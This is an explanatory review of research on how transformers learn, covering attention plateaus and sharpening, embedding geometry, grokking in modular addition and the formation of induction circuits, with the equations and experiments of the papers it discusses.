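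The toy model also helps clarify whether such plateaus are saddle points, which was unclear from the gradient measurements in the 12-digit task. Zucchet and colleagues computed the second derivatives at the start of training and found one direction in which the loss curves downwards. They conclude that training starts near an unstable fixed point. This is true of their quadratic approximation, but the full equations have no fixed point at finite weights. At $w = 0$, for instance, $w$ always increases, so strictly speaking this plateau is a very gentle slope that steepens, not a saddle point.

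### Repetition shortens the plateau

If attention is slow to sharpen because the relevant token is one among many, showing that token more often should help. Zucchet and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition that are common in text.

A name may occur many times within one document. To imitate this, they repeated the relevant vector at $B$ fixed positions, which multiplies its initial share of attention by $B$. The simulated plateau followed

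$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\; T^{0.99}\, B^{-0.99}\, d^{0.49}$$

so a sequence of 512 tokens with eight copies of the relevant one is about as hard as a sequence of 64 tokens with a single copy.

Some facts also recur across documents. Here, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector, with probability $p$, by one special vector that stayed the same throughout training. The matrix learns what to do with this vector much sooner than it learns the rest of $W^*$. That partial knowledge is enough to draw attention to the right position, and the higher attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. In theory the plateau is proportional to

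$$\frac{\sqrt d\; T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$, using the special vector in a quarter of the sequences halves the length of the plateau, and using it in half of them cuts the plateau to a quarter of its original length. The benefit also appears on test sequences without repetition, but it is temporary. The model gets less training on the uncommon directions, so a model trained on varied data eventually does better.

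### The same task in a real transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers with ordinary queries and keys. They moved the relevant token to a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input feature. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but the fitted laws for the plateau's length had different exponents. The table shows how much longer the plateau becomes under these laws when the sequence length or the dimension doubles.

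| Setting | Doubling $T$ | Doubling $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | × 1.99 | × 1.40 |
| One layer, plain gradient descent | × 2.10 | × 2.71 |
| One layer, Adam | × 1.48 | × 2.48 |
| Two layers with four heads each, Adam | × 1.74 | × 2.45 |
| Relevant token always in the same place | × 1.23 | × 2.31 |

The optimiser made the largest difference. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam left the plateau almost a hundred times sooner than plain gradient descent. A fixed position also helped a lot, and the marker feature then hardly mattered, probably because the position embedding is a stronger cue. The toy model predicts the direction of each effect in these transformers but not its size, and it greatly understates the effect of dimension.

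Associative recall is a harder test because the model needs an induction circuit to solve it. The input consists of pairs of tokens followed by one token from an earlier pair, and the model must supply that token's partner. After Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A and a final Z, the answer is Y. With four-layer transformers, Zucchet and colleagues measured the number of steps until accuracy reached 5 per cent:

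$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two sparse attention patterns have to form together. The patterns did appear at the same time, in the third and fourth layers, and the loss dropped only once. They did not test the explanation separately.

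Repetition helped here too. Repeating the queried token within the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using certain tokens more often across sequences made it appear up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, though, the models learned shortcuts. If the queried pair occurs several times, a model can answer with the most frequent value without matching the query to its pair, but this fails on sequences where each pair occurs once.

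These results make sparse attention a plausible source of sudden gains in ability, but Zucchet and colleagues do not claim that it explains all of them. Networks without attention can also learn abruptly. Many reports of emergent abilities in large language models also compare models by total computation, which does not separate the effect of longer training from that of model size.

### A task on which attention stays diffuse

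Not every head has to pick out one token. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single attention layer on sequences of 40 examples, each pairing a five-coordinate vector $x_\ell$ with a number $y_\ell$. Within a sequence, the same linear rule, plus some noise, produces every $y_\ell$ from its $x_\ell$, but the rule changes from one sequence to the next. The model has to predict the number for a final vector $x_q$.

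Early in training, the weight matrices of each head $h$ settled into a form that two numbers describe. The first, $\omega_h$, sets how strongly attention favours examples similar to $x_q$. A negative value favours dissimilar ones. The second, $\mu_h$, multiplies the head's average of the $y_\ell$:

$$\hat y_q = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_{\ell=1}^{40} A^{(h)}_\ell\, y_\ell, \qquad A^{(h)}_\ell \propto e^{\,\omega_h\, x_\ell \cdot x_q}$$

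He et al. divide what follows into two stages. In the first, while both numbers are small, gradient descent changes $\mu_h$ in proportion to $\omega_h$, and $\omega_h$ in proportion to $\mu_h$. Values and attention depend on each other in the same way in single-location regression. As a result, the sum of the two numbers grows in magnitude and their difference shrinks, so both end up with the sign of their initial sum. He et al. call this sign matching. For example, a head that starts with $\omega_h = 0.04$ and $\mu_h = -0.02$ ends up with two positive numbers.

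In the same stage, the $\mu_h$ of all heads also come to sum to zero. With nearly uniform attention, every head outputs roughly the average of the $y_\ell$ times its $\mu_h$. That average contains no information about $x_q$, so it only adds error, and the loss falls if the heads' contributions cancel.

In the second stage, the leading terms of the gradient have almost vanished, and the remaining terms make a finer adjustment, pushing all the $\omega_h$ toward the same magnitude. During training this magnitude first rises and then falls, while the $\mu_h$ continue to grow. A model with two heads finishes with $\omega$ at about $+0.13$ and $-0.13$ and $\mu$ at about $+3.5$ and $-3.5$. A model with one head finishes with $\omega$ at 0.52 and $\mu$ at 1.42, and predicts less accurately.

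With $\omega = 0.13$, the weight on a typical example differs from $1/40$ by only about 30 per cent. The information lies in the small difference between the two heads' averages:

$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{40} \sum_{\ell=1}^{40} y_\ell\, (x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the 40 vectors. This is also the prediction that one would get from a single step of gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero and fits the 40 examples. The transformer computes it in one pass, without any change to its own weights. Every example carries some information about the rule, so sharper attention would throw information away. Attention sharpens during training when the answer depends on few tokens, and it can become more diffuse again when the answer depends on many.

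The theory covers less than the experiments. He et al. derive both stages from an approximate loss that assumes each head can be described by two numbers. They therefore explain the signs and sizes of these numbers, but not how the full matrices reach that simple form. They work out the complete course of training only for two heads and a chosen starting point.

### Earlier one-layer theories

Before these studies, *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known account of how attention becomes selective. Its one-layer model predicts the next token from the current token and an unordered collection of earlier ones. The paper distinguishes common tokens, such as "the", which appear before many different next tokens, from distinct tokens, which appear before only one. Attention starts uniform, and training then shifts weight from common tokens to distinct ones. The distinct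 tokens that occur most often with the current token gain the most weight.

This scanning phase ends in a "snap", after which attention changes only logarithmically and looks frozen. The snap comes after about $2K \ln M / \eta_Y$ steps, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ is the vocabulary size and $\eta_Y$ is the output layer's learning rate. Attention slows down because the softmax gradient contains the factor $g$, which shrinks as the output layer learns to predict correctly. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, raising the output layer's learning rate tenfold made the model converge sooner and left its attention spread over more tokens. They also saw first-layer attention become sparse and then freeze in small transformers trained on Wikipedia text.

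Tian and colleagues' proofs assume that the model has no information about position, that sequences are infinitely long, and that the output layer learns much faster than attention. Huang and colleagues drop all three assumptions in their analysis of regular languages. Each token has a different embedding at every position, sequences have limited length, and the attention and output layers train together from zero. Huang and colleagues still find an early phase in which both layers grow quickly, followed by one in which attention hardly changes while the output layer grows logarithmically. The snap therefore does not depend on these three assumptions, although their analysis needs others, including fixed, orthogonal embeddings and a higher learning rate for attention in the first phase.

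Zucchet and colleagues also drop the assumption that the output layer learns faster. In their equations, the matrix and the attention scores have the same learning rate, but the matrix still changes first because the scores have no gradient until it does. They therefore derive the order of learning that *Scan and Snap* had to assume.

### Why attention never becomes exactly one-hot

An attention pattern is one-hot if a single token has a weight of one and all others have zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so they can only come close to this, and *Sessa* (2026) states how close: the top token among $n$ has a weight of at least $1-\delta$ if its score leads the next best by

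$$\ln\frac{n-1}{\delta}$$

With 512 tokens, putting 99 per cent of the attention weight on one token requires a gap of about 10.8 between its score and the others, and 99.9 per cent requires about 13.1. Each further tenfold reduction in the weight left on the other tokens adds about 2.3 to the required gap.

Larger gaps need larger weights. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the spread between a head's highest and lowest score is at most

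$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert x_{\text{query}}\rVert \max_j \lVert x_j \rVert$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. Finite weights thus put a ceiling on the gap.

Training approaches this ceiling slowly, if at all. As $\alpha$ nears one, the output approaches the relevant token's value, so the factor $v_j - o$ in the score gradient vanishes along with the error. In the equations for single-location regression, the stray attention $1-\alpha$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{T/2t}$ late in training, so training ten times as long reduces it only by a factor of about three. Veličković and colleagues suggest that noise in the training labels also keeps the weights from growing without limit.

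In two of Google's Gemma language models, the spread measured on a code file of about 4,000 tokens averaged 5.7 over heads in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a spread of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can receive more than about 7 per cent of the attention. Some heads had much higher spreads, up to 14.8 in the smaller model, which is enough to allow more than 99 per cent of the attention on one token.

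The necessary gap also grows with the length of the input, so a head whose attention is sharp on training sequences becomes more diffuse on longer ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, and its attention spread out as they enlarged the sets. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proposes replacing softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero and so can keep attention concentrated at any length.

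### What the derivations leave out

Most transformers normalise their vectors, which changes how much the relevant token contributes at the start of training. The average of $T$ unrelated vectors of length one has a length of about $1/\sqrt T$. If the network then rescales this average to length one, as in the model of Tian and colleagues, the relevant token's contribution rises from $1/T$ to about $1/\sqrt T$, or from 0.002 to 0.044 for 512 tokens. The irrelevant tokens' contributions grow by the same factor, so the relevant one is no easier to tell apart. Zucchet and colleagues have no normalisation in their toy model and removed it from the transformers they trained on regression, so the effect of normalisation cannot be judged from their exponents.

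The theories also describe plain gradient descent, but practitioners mostly use Adam. Because Adam rescales its steps, a gradient of order $1/T$ need not produce a step of order $1/T$. This may be why the plateau depends much less on sequence length with Adam, but none of these analyses derives the smaller exponent. Gradient flow has no finite steps, so it cannot capture overshooting. In single-location regression, overshooting is most likely in the middle of the transition, where the loss surface is most sharply curved.

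Depth could matter most, because in a model with many layers, part of the gradient for an early head passes through the attention patterns of later heads, which are also diffuse at first. Along a path through two such heads, the gradient is multiplied by $1/T$ twice, which for 512 tokens reduces it to about four millionths of its original size. Other paths bypass the later heads through the residual stream, but an induction circuit needs the path through both heads. This compounding would produce roughly the steep dependence on the number of pairs seen in associative recall.

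## How do embeddings come to group tokens that play the same role?

Most of the theories of attention described so far treat the token vectors as fixed and describe how a head learns which ones to attend to. In a real model, gradient descent changes the vectors too. A token's embedding receives a gradient only from sequences that contain the token, so how it changes depends on the other tokens in those sequences and the answers the model must predict.

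### Similar contexts, similar gradients

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, work out this dependence for a very simple model, which adds up the embeddings of its input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $U$ to get the logits. Early in training, the embedding $E_x$ of token $x$ changes at roughly the rate

$$\frac{dE_x}{dt} \approx r_x\, U^\top \left( \phi_x - \frac{1}{N}\, U \sum_{x'} c_{x,x'}\, E_{x'} \right)$$

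Here $r_x$ is the share of training sequences that contain $x$, and $\phi_x$ lists how often each answer goes with $x$. The number $c_{x,x'}$ is the probability that a sequence containing $x$ also contains $x'$, and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose that two tokens $a$ and $b$ are equally frequent and occur with the same answers and the same other tokens. Their rates then differ only because each token always occurs together with itself, and subtracting one from the other gives

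$$\frac{d(E_a - E_b)}{dt} \approx -\frac{r}{N}\, U^\top U\,(E_a - E_b)$$

The difference between the two vectors shrinks only in the directions that $U$ reads. Differences in other directions are left over from the random initial weights and don't affect the output. Both vectors also receive the same push from $\phi$. If they started small, this shared part soon outweighs the remaining difference. The position embeddings that merge in a clustering head presumably do so for a similar reason.

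Because of the factor $r_x$, the embedding of a token that is ten times rarer moves ten times more slowly under plain gradient descent. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites an analysis by AlquBoj and colleagues in which these sparse, frequency-dependent updates can make embeddings lag behind the later layers.

Yao and Xu tested which statistics matter by training on three addition tasks. Each input had a key, which was a larger number, and two numbers between 11 and 20 to add to it. In ordinary addition, nearby numbers lead to similar answers, and the vectors for 11 to 20 were soon in numerical order. In the second task, every number had the same distribution of answers and only the accompanying keys differed, but the same order still appeared, though later.

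The third task was modular addition, where both distributions are the same for all ten numbers. The simple model failed to learn it and turned all ten vectors in nearly the same direction. The numbers have different roles in this task, but they differ only in which key goes with which answer, and the gradient above doesn't include that pairing. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer did learn the task and put the numbers in order. Tokens can therefore merge either because they are interchangeable or because the model cannot yet detect how they differ.

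### One step of training on labelled text

With only two possible answers, a single number can describe much of a token's role. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analyse a model that labels a text as positive or negative. One attention head averages the embeddings of the text's tokens, and the average's dot product with a fixed output vector $v$ decides the label. For each token $s$ they define a signed frequency $\alpha_s$: its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the number of tokens in the whole training set. After a single gradient step of size $\eta_0$, the embedding is

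$$E_s^{(1)} = E_s^{(0)} + \frac{\eta_0}{2}\,\alpha_s\, v + \text{error}$$

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens each, and "superb" occurs 60 times in positive reviews and 10 times in negative ones. Then $\alpha = 50/100{,}000 = 0.0005$. If "excellent" has the same counts, it moves by the same amount along $v$. If "dreadful" has the counts reversed, it moves equally far in the opposite direction. A word like "the", about equally common in both kinds of review, hardly moves.

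The head's query vector barely changes in this step. As in single-location regression, the model has to learn something about how tokens relate to the answer before attention can start to select them. Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train only the query. They prove that if the query's direction converges, the head selects every token that fully determines the label, provided each text contains exactly one such token and the rest are uninformative.

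The guarantees need extremely wide embeddings. The formula's error is at most $11\,\eta_0\, d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. Since $\alpha_s$ cannot exceed 1, this bound is smaller than the effect only if $d$ is above 234,000. For ten texts of ten tokens, the result about attention would require $d$ to be about $10^{89}$. For models of ordinary size, the support comes from experiments on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. Wu and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer model to convergence, and a token's overlap with $v$ still followed how strongly the token indicated a positive or negative review.

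### Word associations in language models

In ordinary text, a token's role depends on the words around it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives what a language model learns about these roles in its first training steps. The model has several attention layers, trained together on natural text, with causal masking and positional information. It has no feedforward layers, and its vectors have one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, so the rows of its weight matrices serve as token embeddings. The analysis also assumes small initial weights and gradient descent on the full training set.

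Under these conditions, statistics of the text determine the leading part of each weight matrix. After $s$ steps, the output matrix has grown in proportion to $s$ and contains bigram statistics, meaning how often one word directly follows another. The value matrices grow roughly as $s^2$ and combine bigrams with longer-range co-occurrence. The attention matrices grow eventually as $s^4$, so they start last. They depend partly on a measure of interchangeability:

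$$\Sigma_{ij} \approx P(i)\,P(j) \sum_k P(\text{previous word is } k \mid i)\; P(\text{previous word is } k \mid j)$$

This number is large for two common words that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "happy" scores highly with "sad", "excited" and "scared", and "they" with "she" and "he". "Happy" and "sad" have opposite meanings but can fill the same place in a sentence. The longer-range statistic links words by subject, such as "fish" with "pond" and "lake". Im and colleagues picked these examples from longer lists, so they illustrate the measures but don't show how reliable the measures are.

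For a three-layer model with sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only five training steps. But in a test with these settings on TinyStories, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the level of random guessing among 3,000 words.

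Im and colleagues also examined the first 512 training steps of Pythia-1.4B, a public language model with 24 layers. They gave it one token at a time, recorded the vectors after each layer, and compared the similarities among these vectors with those the theory predicts from web text. The match was very strong in all layers early on, then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. This supports the theory as an account of how training begins. But they acknowledge that the predicted features change the model's output very little.

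Tokens that play different roles can still have similar embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* reports that the vectors of unrelated words often point in similar directions, and links this to repeated training on very common words. Part of the similarity between two embeddings may therefore be common to the whole vocabulary.

### When tokens have to stay apart

In full modular addition, the model adds two numbers. If the vectors for 3 and 4 merged, it would give 3 + 5 and 4 + 5 the same answer. Each equivalence class consists of pairs with the same sum, and the embeddings have to arrange 12 or 17 distinct tokens so that their combinations fall into these classes.

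A suitable arrangement is a 12-hour clock, with hour 0 at an angle of 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and each later hour 30 degrees further round. The average of two hours' vectors represents the pair. The table shows all pairs whose sum is 4, counting 12 as 0.

| Pair | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60° | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 60° | 0.5 |
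| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | 240° | 0.5 |
| 7 and 9 | 240° | 0.87 |
| 8 and 8 | 240° | 1 |

All seven points lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other sums has its own line, and neighbouring lines are 15 degrees apart, so later layers can read the answer from a point's direction unless the point lies at the centre. The six pairs of opposite hours all end up at the centre but have six different sums, so a single 12-hour circle cannot solve the whole task. With an odd number of tokens, no two are exactly opposite, although some averages still come close to the centre.

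### Two forces between pairs

In *Clustering and Alignment*, Tiberiu Muşat trained a small network on addition modulo 17. The network adds two embeddings, each with two coordinates, and passes the sum through a hidden layer of 32 neurons. The embeddings usually settled into a grid and sometimes into a circle. On a grid, equal steps between vectors represent equal steps between numbers, so the vectors for 3 and 5 have the same sum as the vectors for 2 and 6. Pairs with the same answer therefore form clusters of coinciding points. On a circle, these pairs line up as in the clock.

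Muşat explains both shapes by two forces that pairs exert on each other through the layers that classify them:

- Clustering pulls together pairs with the same answer and pushes apart pairs with different answers. The push grows stronger as the points get closer, because the classifier has to fit a boundary between them.
- Alignment acts only between pairs on the same side of the origin. It draws a pair in the direction of others that have its answer, and away from the direction of those that don't.

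Muşat attributes alignment to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This keeps the hidden neurons' biases small, so a neuron can adjust little except the direction it responds to.

To test the explanation, Muşat replaced the network with 17 particles that moved only under these two forces. The particles formed circles, grids and imperfect grids. With all force constants set to 1, 17 of 100 simulations formed a circle and the others averaged 36 grid imperfections. In the network setting that produced the most circles, 18 of 100 networks formed a circle and the others averaged 32 imperfections. Doubling the alignment force in the simulation raised the number of circles to 56, and halving it left none.

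The simulation shows that two such forces are enough to produce the shapes, but not that the network's gradients have this form, because Muşat inferred the formulas from trained networks and did not compare them with measured gradients. The simulation also rescales the particles at every step to keep their spread constant, which the network does not do. When weaker alignment eliminated the circles, the simulated grids had only 36 imperfections, whereas networks in the setting without circles averaged 102. Muşat suggests that weight decay also strengthens clustering, but the simulations he reports vary only the alignment force.

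### Grokking and its three phases

Circles in modular addition first attracted attention because of grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Networks trained on small arithmetic tasks could fit all their training examples and still fail on new ones, then suddenly succeed after much more training. Nanda and colleagues looked inside such a network in 2023 and divided its training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The network first stores individual examples. Accuracy on new examples then stays low while circular features grow, and jumps once weight decay has removed the stored examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the jump as the point when a slowly forming mechanism becomes visible in the test results.

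The delay depends on the amount of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses addition modulo 97 with 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for training, and states that networks given a larger share generalise without the delay. But the share alone can't determine whether the delay occurs, because He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed grokking in addition modulo 23 when training on three quarters of all pairs.

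He and colleagues also divide training into three stages, but draw the boundaries differently. In the first stage, memorisation, the circular features are already growing, mixed with others that fit the training examples. The network gets (3, 9) right if it has trained on (9, 3), but fails on pairs it has seen in neither order. In the second stage, the dominant feature keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. In the third stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100 per cent.

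A network can develop these features without memorising first. They also appeared when He and colleagues trained on every possible pair, so there were no unseen examples on which test accuracy could lag behind training accuracy.

### Why waves, and which ones

When numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, their coordinates rise and fall as a wave as one counts through them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives these waves from the training data. For a fixed first number $a$, the answer is always the second number shifted by $a$. Shifting a wave around the circle changes its phase but not its frequency. In the gradient equations for small weights, each frequency therefore evolves separately within a neuron.

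A neuron in their network has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the sizes of the same wave in the three sets. When the phases match, the equations reduce to

$$\dot u = C\,v\,w - \lambda u, \qquad \dot v = C\,u\,w - \lambda v, \qquad \dot w = C\,u\,v - \lambda w$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $C$ is a constant. If all three sizes equal $m$, then $\dot m = C m^2 - \lambda m$, so the wave grows only if $m$ is above $\lambda/C$. Weight decay sets a threshold, and a neuron whose initial waves all fall below it shrinks towards zero.

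The square also makes small initial advantages decisive. Without weight decay and with $C = 1$, by the time a wave that starts at 0.012 reaches 1, one that starts at 0.010 has reached only 0.057. He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which every frequency in a neuron starts with a random size and phase, and the one with the best combination of large size and well-matched phases takes over. In their main experiment, each of 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies available for 23 numbers.

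He and colleagues analysed this competition by describing the weights as waves from the outset. The derivation by Wang and colleagues explains why waves are the right description for this task. Both analyses assume small weights, so they can predict which wave gets ahead but not its final size. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) adds that in a related two-layer network the waves emerge one after another, and that training passes close to a saddle point before each new one.

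An experiment by Wang and colleagues, who gave random labels to 10 per cent of the training pairs, supports the role of weight decay. Without weight decay, the network learned every label, right or wrong, and failed on all new pairs. With weight decay of 0.0001, it still learned the wrong labels but solved almost all new pairs. At 0.0005, it solved new pairs and no longer reproduced the wrong labels. At 0.001, it failed to learn at all. Most neurons shrank towards zero during training, and the few that grew were mostly dominated by one frequency.

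Many frequencies also solve the problem of points near the centre. A neuron's contribution for the numbers $x$ and $y$ contains the factor $\cos^2(\pi k (x-y)/p)$, where $k$ is its frequency and $p$ the modulus. For $k = 1$, this factor is the squared distance from the centre in the clock example. With $p = 23$, the pair 3 and 9 gives a factor of 0.47 for $k = 1$ but only 0.005 for $k = 2$, so neurons with frequency 2 contribute almost nothing to that answer, and it has to come from neurons with other frequencies.

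He and colleagues calculated the combined result for a network that represents all frequencies equally. For inputs 3 and 9, the correct answer, 12, has the highest logit, at 10.5 in arbitrary units. Some of the flaw remains, because the doubles of the inputs, 6 and 18, get 4.75 each, while every other number gets −1.

### Circles without arithmetic

Language models also arrange the months of the year in a circle, although few texts involve adding months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how often words occur together. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear in the same passage depends mostly on how many months apart they are. The table of these frequencies looks the same if every month is shifted by the same amount, so waves describe it too. Word embedding models, which learn only from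 such tables, come to represent the strongest waves.

For months, the strongest wave is the slowest, which completes one cycle per year and arranges the months in a circle in calendar order, with neighbouring months close together. In the modular addition network, the initial weights determine the frequency, so it need not be the lowest. On a circle of 17 numbers with frequency 5, the order is 0, 7, 14, 4, 11 and so on, and the distance between two numbers on the circle indicates little about how they are related.

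The circle of months persisted even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words depend on the time of year and their co-occurrence with the months carries the same pattern. The theory predicts the final arrangement in word embedding models, and the vectors inside large language models match this prediction well. However, the theory does not describe how those models reach the arrangement during training. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords.

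### Clustering from layer to layer

Some papers on transformers use "clustering" to mean that vectors at different positions can move closer together from layer to layer in a trained model, as attention repeatedly mixes them. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) study this in a simplified transformer without feedforward layers. They prove that, under mild conditions, if the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix is positive, every vector converges to one of two opposite points as the number of layers grows without limit. Words with different roles can converge to the same point, so this process can erase distinctions that the embeddings acquired in training.

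Training can counteract the clustering that attention causes. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, treat the tokens of a long text as a continuous cloud of points. They keep the attention weights fixed and train only the feedforward layers, with a penalty on large weights. In the optimal solution, attention first gathers the cloud into a clustered state. The cloud stays close to that state through the middle layers, because moving it there would incur the penalty without helping the output much. Near the last layers, the feedforward weights can move the cloud out of that state if this lowers the loss.

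Isobe and colleagues also prove that a single gradient step can produce this late escape in a model whose tokens start out clustered. In simulations with 64 tokens in two dimensions, the strength of the escape depended on the attention matrix and the target. They point to reports of sharp changes in the last layers of pretrained language models, but have not tested whether the same mechanism causes them.

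## How do two attention layers come to work as one induction circuit?

Gradient descent forms both heads of an induction circuit, even though each seems to be of little use without the other. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain how in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. An untrained first layer averages over all earlier tokens, so each position already receives a weak signal from the token before it. The second layer can learn from that signal, and strengthening it in the first layer then lowers the loss.

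### The circuit in the weights

Muşat and colleagues first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feedforward layers. The task is again associative recall, with eight item-label pairs. With three pairs, for example, the answer to K 3 F 7 Q 1 F is 7. Every sequence pairs up 16 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32, so the model can't store the pairs in its weights and has to read the answer from its input.

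After 300 training steps, the circuit is visible in the weights. To see it, Muşat and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices by the embeddings. For example, $(W_Q\, p_t)\cdot(W_K\, p_j)$ is the first-layer attention score from position $t$ to position $j$ based on position alone. Repeating this for all tokens and positions gives a grid of numbers for each layer. Each grid has one dominant block, where a block is a pairing such as token with token or position with position.

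| Layer | Dominant block | Large entries | Effect in K 3 F 7 Q 1 F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Position with position | Each position with the one before it | The position of 7 takes in F |
| Second attention layer | Current token with the token retrieved by the first layer | Each token with itself | The last F attends to the position of 7 |
| Output layer | Token retrieved by the second layer | Each token with itself | The logit of 7 rises |

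The rest of each grid is mostly noise from the random initial weights and random training batches. The grids describe the whole model because they determine its attention scores and outputs for any input. A prefix-matching score only describes the model's behaviour on the sequences tested.

### Why 28D² weights stay in 19 dimensions

To explain where this structure comes from, Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further. Items, labels and positions are now random vectors with $D$ coordinates. Each label has its item's position vector with the two halves swapped by a fixed matrix $M$, so a head can learn which label belongs to which item. The query has no position vector.

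Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so each piece of information stays in its own slots. One matrix per layer replaces the query and key matrices, and there are no value matrices. The three remaining matrices are $2D \times 2D$, $4D \times 4D$ and $8D \times D$, for a total of $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D = 32$.

The theorem states that training uses only 19 dimensions of this space, whatever the values of $D$ and the number of pairs $N$. It has three main assumptions:

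- All weights start at zero.
- Every step follows the gradient of the population loss, which is the average over all possible data instead of a batch.
- The data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all the items and labels together, or all the position vectors, leaves their distribution unchanged.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose the gradient for one block of weights had an entry linking coordinate 3 of the items to coordinate 5. Flipping the sign of coordinate 3 in every item and label leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average gradient stays the same. But the flip also reverses the sign of that entry, so the entry must be zero. A similar argument, swapping coordinates 3 and 5, shows that their diagonal entries are equal. This holds for every pair of coordinates, so the block is a single number times the identity matrix $I$.

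A block that links content to position must vanish, because flipping the sign of all position vectors would reverse it. A block that links position to position can have two numbers, one for $I$ and one for $M$, since the argument may use only rotations that respect the swap between items and labels. The first matrix therefore has the form

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha_2 I + \alpha_3 M \end{pmatrix}$$

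The same rules leave 12 numbers, $\beta_1$ to $\beta_{12}$, in the second matrix and four, $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_4$, in the output matrix. Zero weights have this form and every gradient step preserves it, so training that starts from zero stays within the 19 dimensions. Ordinary batches add noise that the theorem excludes, but in runs with 4, 8 and 16 pairs the plotted weights still showed the predicted pattern.

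### Three numbers and the order in which they grow

Only three of the 19 numbers end up large, and together they form the induction circuit. Of these, $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to its item, $\beta_2$ makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and $\gamma_3$ outputs that label. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero throughout training, the loss curve was nearly the same but dropped slightly sooner. So on this task, the circuit can form without even temporary contributions from other parts of the weights.

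For the rest of their analysis they train only these three numbers, now written $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, by gradient flow from zero. They also assume that all vectors are orthogonal with length one and that the query always repeats the last item. The correct label's position then gives its item the attention weight $r$, and the query gives the correct label the weight $A$:

$$r = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}, \qquad A = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r} + 2N - 1}$$

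For many pairs, and while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are still small, their gradient equations reduce to

$$\dot\gamma \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \dot\beta \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \dot\alpha \approx \beta\,\dot\beta$$

The output weight $\gamma$ grows first. With uniform attention, the second layer returns the average of all items and labels in the context. This average includes the correct label, so it is a slightly better prediction than zero. With 100 pairs, the loss falls only from 1 to 0.995.

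The model learns $\beta$ next, because the untrained first layer already acts as a weak previous-token head. In K 3 F 7 Q 1 F, the position of 7 averages over K, 3 and F (no position attends to itself in this model), so F makes up a third of what it retrieves. F makes up only a quarter at the position of Q and a fifth at the position of 1. The label directly after an item always contains the largest share of it, so the query can learn to attend to the label based on that share. The signal is weak because the item's share at its label and the label's share of the query's attention both shrink as $1/N$, which makes the gradient of $\beta$ of order $1/N^2$.

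$\alpha$ comes last because a stronger trace of the item helps only to the extent that the second layer uses it. The gradient of $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta$, so the first layer learns slowly at first and speeds up as the second layer improves.

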